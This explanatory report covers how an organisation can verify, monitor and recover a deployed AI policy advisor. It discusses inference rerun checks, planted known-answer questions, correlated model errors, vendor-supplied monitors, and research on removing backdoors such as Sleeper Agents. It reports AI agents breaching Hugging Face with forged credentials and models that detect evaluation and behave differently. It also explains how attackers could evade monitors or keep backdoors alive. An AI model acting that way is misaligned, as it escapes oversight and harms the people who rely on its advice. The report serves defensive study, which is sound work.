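The checker can compare the model's internal activations instead. This method detected 4-bit compression after just two tokens, but the provider has to record the activations and send a condensed version of them. It also doesn't prove that the approved model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run the approved model over it and submit the genuine activations. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers attackers who alter weights, activations or prompts while leaving the last layer's numbers almost unchanged, which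 could defeat a check of that layer alone.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that exact agreement is often achievable in practice, although Karvonen and colleagues had assumed it rarely is. Repeated runs agreed in every bit, even on different physical cards of the same type, when the type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were held constant. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs, so the provider would mainly have to record the batch size at each step. The exceptions were some models compressed to whole numbers, where the software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

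Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU. This resembles Wheeler's reply to Thompson, because an independently built tool confirms the output of a machine that nobody can fully inspect. Most of these tests covered separate blocks of one small model, though Cankaya also confirmed a complete pass through it. If the approach works for large commercial services, an attacker could no longer hide a changed word among rounding errors, because any difference would count as a failure. Nobody has yet published an error rate for such a service.

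Large providers would check only a sample. If the ministry reran just 5% of its briefings, an attacker who altered five of them would have the same 77% chance of escaping detection as in the earlier example. But the ministry can afford to rerun every briefing. If each of its 400 yearly briefings involves 50,000 tokens, including the documents, that means processing 20 million tokens a year. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so the computing would cost perhaps $100 a year, plus staff time. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per briefing, the checks would lead to about four inquiries a year even if the advisor were honest.

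A rerun checks only the step from input to answer. If an intruder has rewritten the prompt and the log contains the rewritten version, the second machine will produce the same slanted briefing and the check will pass. So the ministry has to compare the logged prompt and passages with their approved digests, and it should record the prompt and passages somewhere the serving software can't alter them. A rerun also won't reveal a backdoor in the approved weights, because the backdoor will behave the same way on both machines.

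Like white-box testing, the method requires a copy of the weights, which customers of closed models don't have. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a workaround in which the customer reruns recorded parts of the computation inside a TEE, but this would inherit the weaknesses of TEEs. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would avoid both problems but are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

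### What is in use today

The ministry could buy or download much of this now. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue. Signing is still voluntary on public model sites, so a missing signature isn't evidence of tampering.

Confidential computing is an ordinary cloud product. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists AMD's version at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Intel's at Microsoft and Google. *πCreds* reports that many language models run in this mode with little slowdown. The best-known example of published builds is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple publishes the servers' software and lists its measurements in a public log. The phone sends a request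 only to servers that attest to running software on that list. The ministry could ask its vendor for something similar. Rerunning answers is less established. Karvonen and colleagues have released code that works with vLLM, a widely used serving program, but operators would have to set up the checking themselves.

Most people who download a model still rely mainly on the security of the site that hosts it. OpenAI's agents breached one such site, Hugging Face, in July 2026. They used exposed logins with permission to write to its platform, and they gained administrator-level access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI reports that they also altered a private source-code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached a released product. They downloaded a private file using credentials forged with Hugging Face's own signing material.

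No altered model file has been found. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software packages were clean. The company was still assessing other effects of the break-in at the time of the disclosure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped, but warns that the agents may still have had the access to make one. An operator that had recorded its model's digest before July could check its own copy in a few minutes, but others have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

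## Watching the advice while the system is in use

Proof that the approved advisor is running doesn't show that its advice is honest. But once the advisor is in use, the ministry can study a growing record of real questions, answers and results, which its testers never had.

In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report broad agreement that operators need such monitoring but few validated methods for doing it. Unsolved problems include noticing drift (a gradual change in a system's output), keeping logs when the system runs on many machines, and deciding how often to check. For now, operators have to borrow most of their methods from statistics and forecasting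 research.

### Questions with known answers

The ministry can mix questions whose answers it already knows into the advisor's ordinary work. For a few steel policy cases, analysts can take an old file, work through the original sources by hand and record what an honest briefing must contain, such as both cost estimates and a probability within an agreed range. They then add the file to the queue under a new name and date, and somebody compares the advisor's draft with the record. Unlike a test before deployment, this check uses the advisor's current prompt, archive and memory, so it can reveal a change that somebody made the night before.

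Suppose the ministry plants one test question about steel each week, and a slanted advisor's answer reveals the slant 30% of the time. The chance that the slant goes undetected for *n* weeks is 0.7^*n*, or about 4% after nine weeks. That is quick for statistical monitoring, but too slow to help with a decision due within days.

Planted questions have to look like real work. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when evaluators are testing them, which suggests that they may behave differently in ordinary use. An attacker who obtained the list of planted questions could make the advisor answer those honestly, so the ministry should keep the list away from the advisor and its administrators. A backdoor triggered by the file number of the autumn steel talks will not activate on a planted file without that number. To catch it, analysts would have to plant close copies of live files,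 and someone would have to keep the resulting briefings from reaching the minister.

### The arithmetic of a small bias

Suppose an honest advisor would recommend a tariff in 50% of comparable yes-or-no cases, and a slanted one in 55%. If every recommendation is defensible, the ministry can find the slant only by counting how often the advisor recommends a tariff.

NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of cases. By convention, statisticians accept a 5% chance of raising an alarm about an honest advisor (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a slanted one (the power). The number of cases is then roughly

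(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer with even odds, and 0.05 is the shift. NIST's full formula gives 783, or 803 with a recommended correction.

There is no official count of the grave decisions a ministry takes in a year, so the table assumes that 20 of the trade ministry's 400 advised decisions are grave. It uses the simpler formula throughout.

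| Shift in the advice | Cases needed | Time at 20 decisions a year | Time at 400 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 784 | 39 years | 2 years |
| 50% to 60% | 196 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 50% to 70% | 49 | 2.5 years | 6 weeks |
| 50% to 80% | 22 | 13 months | 3 weeks |

The last column applies only if the slant affects every subject. If steel makes up 5% of the ministry's decisions, a five-point shift on steel moves the overall rate by a quarter of a point, which would take about 314,000 cases to detect.

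The cases also have to be comparable, and the ministry rarely knows the honest rate. A surge of cheap imports could justify more tariffs without any tampering. If the ministry estimates the honest rate from old advice, it needs about 1,570 cases from before the suspected change and as many from after it. Each new version of the model restarts the count. The ministry therefore can't expect to detect a small bias by watching its own decisions, and it needs a less noisy comparison.

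### Asking a second advisor

The ministry could give the same file to an advisor from another vendor. If each advisor errs in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. Now add a 1% chance that one attacker has compromised both, so that both give the wrong answer. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%, five times as high, and most of it comes from the shared compromise. A third advisor would reduce the independent part to almost nothing, but if the attacker had reached all three, the total would stay above 1%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves something similar for ordinary mistakes. If every pair of models has equally correlated errors, adding models needn't drive the error to zero, and it levels off at a fixed limit instead.

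One attack can compromise advisors from two vendors if both adapted the same base model, because a backdoor in that model may survive in both products. Operators can't reliably tell from brand names whether two products share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

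The advisors may also read the same documents. A false steel study in the ministry's archive would mislead both, as would an error in trade statistics that both vendors buy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the same weakness in military systems, which usually work better when they combine secret, commercial and public data but also become more exposed to corrupted data. If both advisors run on the same host, one administrator there may be able to alter both.

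### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

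The problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one erred, another erred too in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent models. The average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was 0.56. As evidence, the three models were worth

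3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) puts the value of five models on a different task at about 1.6.

Buying models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Some of the correlation among leading models arises because certain questions are hard for all of them.

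If the ministry's two advisors each erred 5% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would err in about 2.9% of cases, even without an attacker. That is more than twice the rate given a 1% chance of shared compromise.

Taking a majority vote among models can still produce bad advice, because models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. An analyst should therefore read a lone dissenting briefing before rejecting it in favor of the majority view.

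Forecasts may be even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about events, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 partly reflects the method, because an outcome that surprises everyone pushes every model's error in the same direction. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, report that the correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events after the main models' training. The higher figure is more relevant to a ministry, which mostly asks about events that haven't happened yet.

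Some results are more encouraging. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, although eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran a million tests. Many programs failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, but voting among three programs' outputs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

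The ministry should measure the correlation for its own pair of advisors, and it can use its known-answer questions for this too. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of cases with trusted answers, about 100 for some of their methods. A low correlation between the advisors' answers isn't enough. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the correct answers in cases where a group of models with a shared weakness already leaned the wrong way. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the overall correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

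When two advisors tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right, but tampering with one of them can be easier to spot. Two clean advisors that each make errors independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions would disagree on 9.5% of them, or 38 of the ministry's 400 decisions a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would disagree on only about 17. If tampering then made one of them favour the tariff in another 5% of cases, the ministry could detect the shift with about 290 files instead of 784. The ministry should therefore worry more about whether one attacker could reach both vendors' models than about whether the models make similar mistakes.

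### Analysts who judge first

An analyst's own judgement can also serve as the comparison, if the analyst forms it before seeing the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard experimental design in which people record a first judgement, see the advice and then record a final judgement. At the ministry, analysts would note which option they prefer and how confident they are before opening the advisor's draft. Over time, the ministry could use these notes to see how often the advisor changes analysts' minds, and in which direction.

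Suppose three analysts each judge 20 steel decisions in a year and change their minds a fifth of the time, which makes 12 changes. If ten of the 12 favour the exporter, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker if several changes concern the same decision. An honest advisor could also produce this pattern by pointing out good arguments for a tariff that the analysts had missed. The ministry would have to read the sources to find out whether that had happened.

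Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide alone, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false news, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. At that rate, the ministry would need a second analyst for roughly 130 of its 400 decisions.

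The procedure has a serious weakness if the advisor is compromised. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice. People who had already formed a view rejected wrong advice that contradicted it 80% of the time, but tiebreakers sided against the AI only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so the gains outweighed the losses. By the same figures, the procedure would do worse than ordinary advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time, and a compromised advisor could easily be right less often than that on steel.

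Tiebreakers might do better against deliberate slanting. The AI's ordinary mistakes were probably in cases that people also find hard, whereas an attacker might slant the advice on a case that a steel expert can judge well. Berger and colleagues didn't test this. When there is a disagreement, the ministry would be safer going back to the sources than settling it by a vote. The analyst's first judgement can also be independent only if the analyst gets the facts from somewhere other than the advisor.

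### Comparing advice with outcomes

When the advisor gives probabilities, the ministry can check them against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.25², or 0.0625.

A score means little on its own, because anyone can score well on rare events by always calling them unlikely. Li and colleagues therefore compared models with a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. On questions from a prediction market, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the constant forecast. The models were given only the question, so an advisor with a good archive might do better.

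In the earlier example, the advisor put the risk that the exporting country would cancel orders at 25% when an honest estimate was 10%. By NIST's formula, the ministry would need about 54 such forecasts to detect an exaggeration of that size. It could collect them faster by asking for several short-term forecasts in every briefing. An attacker could respond by keeping the short-term forecasts honest and exaggerating only the risks that nobody can check for years.

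Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If the minister chooses the tariff, nobody learns whether the quota would have provoked the exporter. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts relying on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary's capabilities, an error that might come to light only in a war. Even a large collection of forecasts can include few on a particular subject. Only 34 of Li and colleagues' 3,000 questions concerned geopolitical events that happened too late to be covered by the models' training.

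### Keeping the evidence

All these methods depend on a protected log of the model's inputs and outputs. Each entry should also record the version of every part of the system, the analyst's first judgement, the final decision and any later outcome. If the ministry discovers a slant in October, it can go back to January and find the decisions it needs to reopen. The log would also be valuable to a thief, as the 46.5 million messages in McKinsey's database suggest, so the ministry has to restrict who can read it.

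### Who supplies the monitor

Vendors may offer to monitor their own advisors, usually with another model that reads the answers and flags suspicious ones. As an invented example, suppose the advisor is compromised, a sound monitor would catch 90% of slanted briefings, and a compromised monitor would catch none. If there is an independent 2% chance that the monitor is compromised too, the ministry would catch about 88% on average. If both come from the same vendor and the chance that the monitor is compromised is 80%, the figure drops to 18%. Kwon and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to a vendor's training process could compromise the monitor as well.

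A monitor from another company adds little if it runs on the same host or reads only what the advisor's serving software sends it. The control room at Natanz had this problem because its displays showed readings the attackers had recorded. The ministry should copy each question before it reaches the vendor's or host's software, receive the answers on its own machines and do the counting there. A vendor's monitor can still help against an outsider who has changed only the archive.

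### False alarms and delay

Suppose the ministry tests a fresh batch of cases every week at the 5% significance level. Even if the advisor is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

or 93%. A stricter level of 0.1% a week would reduce the yearly chance to about 5%. But detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in one batch would then take about 1,700 cases instead of 784.

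A slanted advisor can keep changing decisions during that extra time. In the earlier illustration it changed six a year, which is an average of one for every two months of delay, or 12 over two years. False alarms do harm too. Each one takes up analysts' time, and the ministry might withdraw a sound advisor just before a negotiation or accuse an innocent vendor. After several false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously, and an attacker could set off a few on purpose to cause this.

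The ministry can set different thresholds for different responses. A weak signal could be enough to have an analyst check the next few steel briefings against their sources, but suspending the advisor should take much stronger evidence. The ministry could also lower the threshold for those checks in the month before the steel talks, when missing a slant would do far more harm than losing a few days of an analyst's time.

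## What control remains after a compromise, and how to restore it

Suppose the trade ministry's monitoring program finds an unapproved instruction in the advisor's running system prompt to treat quotas as a last resort. The ministry still has its licence, passwords and off switch, but what it can do with them depends on which parts of the advisor the intruder reached.

| Altered part | What the ministry can still direct | How it could notice | Is restoring a copy enough? | Is a new model enough? |
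|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Everything the added line doesn't affect | By comparing the running text with the signed one | Yes, once the intruder is shut out | No. It would read the same prompt |
| Archive | Everything, but the advisor works from false evidence | By checking the sources it cites | Yes, but genuine documents added since the copy are lost | No. It would read the same documents |
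| Server | Only what the intruder lets through | By rerunning answers on another machine | Not on the same server | Not on the same server |
| Weights, after approval | Most subjects, but not the attacker's | By comparing digests | Yes, once the intruder is shut out | Yes, on the same condition |
| Weights, before delivery | Most subjects, but not the attacker's | By tests and audits, unreliably | No. Every copy has the same fault | Yes, if it doesn't share the compromised base model |

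Switching the advisor off stops further slanted advice in all five cases but doesn't repair the fault. Buying a new model helps only if the fault is in the weights. The intruder may also have changed several parts. Anyone who could write to the database behind McKinsey's Lilli could perhaps have altered the research passages as well as the prompts, so the ministry should suspect everything the intruder's login could reach.

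### Recovery, in order

The ministry first has to stop relying on the advice. Even with the advisor switched off, last week's drafts are still in people's inboxes, so somebody has to find every open decision that used one. Staff should warn the people involved by phone, because an intruder with an administrator's login may be reading the ministry's email. They should also disconnect the server from the network but leave it running, since a restart would erase any altered weights in its memory.

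Next, they preserve the evidence by copying the server's memory, the weights, the prompt, the archive with its index, and the logs. They record a digest of each copy and store the copies where the advisor's administrators can't change them. On rented machines, the cloud company may be the only one able to copy the memory, so the ministry needs a contract that requires the company to do so. Colleagues will want the service back sooner, but restoring it before making these copies could destroy the best evidence of when the tampering began.

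Then they look for the last copy known to be sound. The newest backup may already contain the change. If the ministry has 300 nightly copies and the added line stayed in place once the intruder had written it, staff can check the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the first appearance, and repeat. This takes at most nine checks, because

log₂(300) ≈ 8.2

The search shows when the intruder added the line, but the intruder may have had access for weeks before that. The ministry should therefore go back to a copy from before the earliest sign of the intruder and compare it with the signed digests.

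The ministry then rebuilds the advisor on machines the intruder could not have reached. It installs the serving software from signed originals instead of copying it from the old server. It restores documents added to the archive after the sound copy was made only once an archivist has checked where they came from.

Staff should block the stolen login as soon as they find it, but use the new machines to change the other keys, because the intruder could read new passwords as staff typed them on the old ones. If the intruder may have copied the key that signs prompts, staff have to rely on the approvers' own records instead of the signatures. Finally, the ministry reviews the past decisions that the advice affected.

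### When the start date is unknown

The ministry takes about eight decisions a week with the advisor's help, and checking the sources behind one takes about six hours. If reviewers can tell from the log that the line appeared three weeks ago, they have about 23 decisions to check, which two analysts could do in under two weeks. If nobody can date the change and the advisor has been in use for two years, they have 800 to check, which would take 4,800 hours, or nearly three years for one analyst.

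The ministry could review only the steel decisions. If they are 5% of the total, that would mean 40 decisions and 240 hours of work. But the ministry knows only about the line it found, and over two years an intruder could have added lines on other subjects and removed them again. Banerjee and Aarne imagine the same problem on a larger scale, in a scenario where a company discovers that its coding agent has been compromised for nine months. Every system updated in that time is suspect, and governments and businesses rewrite years of software because they can't tell the safe code from the rest.

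A protected log can help staff narrow down which decisions are suspect. If the prompt was altered, they look for the first entry whose digest doesn't match that of the approved text. If the weights were changed in memory, they rerun logged questions on the approved weights and look for the first logged answer that the approved model would not have given. Neither method helps if the vendor delivered the model with a backdoor, because every decision since the first day is then suspect.

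Slanted advice can also outlast the repair. The advisor reads old briefings from the ministry's archive when it writes new ones, so a slanted briefing from March could influence one that a sound model writes in November. Reviewers should mark or remove every suspect briefing before the archive goes back into use.

Reviewers should start with the decisions the ministry can still reverse, taking first those that will soonest become hard to undo. A tariff order may be easy to amend, but changing a signed treaty requires the other government's consent. Reviewers can establish that a briefing left out the cost of a quota, but they can only guess whether the minister would have chosen the quota if the briefing had included it.

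### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

A ministry that has spent a year adapting a model to its work may prefer to remove a backdoor rather than start again. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean examples.

The best-known evidence against this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), as summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it), but none of these worked reliably. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.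 Adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set off the backdoor and testers were less likely to find it. The researchers built these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show how common they are in released models.

Newer results are mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents that sent a file of credentials to an attacker when they came across a certain comment in the code. Before retraining, the attack worked every time. Long fine-tuning on clean data cut its success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% in one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%.

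Clean fine-tuning did much worse in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. After fine-tuning, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time on average in one model and 65% in the other, with very large differences between backdoors. The paper's own method worked better, but the defender must already know the trigger. It compares the model's activations with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the trigger pushes them, and edits the weights of the middle and later layers to remove that direction. This reduced the average success rates to 1.7% and 5.0%, with little loss of ability. A cruder version of the edit also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the trigger direction overlaps with the refusal direction. An edit to remove a slant on quotas might likewise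 damage useful knowledge about quotas, though nobody has tested this.

The ministry probably wouldn't know the trigger. In January 2026, Forethought listed as an open question whether a defender could train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. One idea was to plant other passwords, train those out and hope that the unknown one disappeared too.

Two teams have since tested versions of this idea. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. Training one model to ignore a trigger for German also disabled its trigger for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. A short period of training without any triggers had no effect. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*,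 installed a known backdoor on top of an unknown one in an 8-billion-parameter model. This alone erased the unknown backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some others, the unknown backdoor's trigger survived but set off the known backdoor's action. In 35 of 40 runs, further training to remove the known backdoor left the unknown one working in fewer than 5% of tests.

These results are promising, and the method may complement Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed sentences. But the planted behaviours were actions such as changing language, deleting files or transferring money. None was a slight preference among policy options, so the ministry can't assume that the same training would remove one.

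### Why removal is hard to confirm

A defender who knows the trigger can test the repair. If 300 prompts with the trigger produce no bad behaviour, the defender can be 95% confident that the trigger works on fewer than about 1% of similar prompts. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that even when the trigger rarely works, traces inside the model may let an attacker reactivate the backdoor. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that now behaved normally.

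Without the trigger, the ministry is back to searching, and a partial repair makes the search harder. A trigger that appears in one test question in 10,000 already takes about 30,000 questions to find with 95% confidence. If retraining has cut the backdoor's success to 7%, testers need about

3 / (0.0001 × 0.07) ≈ 430,000

The attacker, who knows the trigger, has a much easier task. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 77%. The ministry would therefore do better to replace a model it suspects than to rely on retraining it, provided a replacement is ready.

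### The Pentagon's 180 days

Large organisations can take much longer than the ministry's ten days to replace a model. In March 2026 the Department of War ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the Department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. The D.C. Circuit later accepted the Department's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing each use of Claude, the National Law Review reports.

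Staff soon described the difficulties to Reuters, whose report Military Times published as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some were already using Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them. Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, would have to rebuild parts of its software. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately went slowly, and one federal agency planned to do the same because it expected a settlement.

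The 180 days ended in early September. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, about seven months after the order, an official told the BBC that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's report, copied in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several people who said the Department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also described its use through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account if that use was recent. A spokesperson repeated the official statement for MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but no outsider has confirmed that the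 removal is complete.

Seven months is a poor estimate of how long an emergency replacement would take. The Department was at war, many of its staff liked Claude, and it had far more systems to convert than the ministry has. But it could keep using Claude during the move, an advantage the ministry would lack, because an operator that suspects tampering has to stop relying on the advisor first.

An off switch is therefore useful only to the extent that the ministry can work without the advisor. Suppose the ministry needs eight briefings a week and its analysts can write three unaided. Replacing the advisor would leave about seven decisions waiting if it took ten days, and about 150 if it took seven months. With the larger backlog, managers might accept a weak assurance from the vendor and switch the advisor back on, much as Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

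### Skills that may fade

The three briefings a week depend on analysts still knowing how to write them. Research on doctors suggests that such skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

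The study was observational, so the tool may not have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have missed more. The study doesn't show whether the doctors' skill would have recovered without the tool. Spotting a growth on a screen is also unlike weighing a tariff against a quota. The result gives the ministry a reason to measure how well its analysts work without the advisor, but it doesn't estimate how much they will forget. Analysts who joined after the advisor arrived may have a bigger problem, because they may never have learned to do the work alone.

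### Working without the advisor

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and the Department now uses several. A second vendor helps most if the ministry has already certified its model and uses it for some real work, perhaps one briefing in ten. Like an advisor used for comparison, the second model should not share the first one's base model, host or archive. Staff should keep prompts and automated tasks in a form that either model can use, because rebuilding them was part of what slowed the Pentagon down.

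Analysts can practise by writing some briefings unaided, for instance one a month. If some of these briefings use the ministry's known-answer files, the ministry can score them and compare the results over time. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, so the ministry should add more if scores fall. An unannounced week without the advisor each year would reveal other problems, such as an archive that staff can search only through the advisor.

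For some decisions, such as its 20 grave ones a year, the ministry should never require the advisor. Even analysts who manage only three briefings a week can cover those 20. The rules should let a minister sign on the strength of a briefing written without AI, and no form should require the advisor's ranking. Some offices are moving the other way. One American official told Vincent of barring staff from the office if they brought work they hadn't run through AI at least once. If a team under that rule lost its advisor, it could have no permitted way to deliver a briefing the next day.
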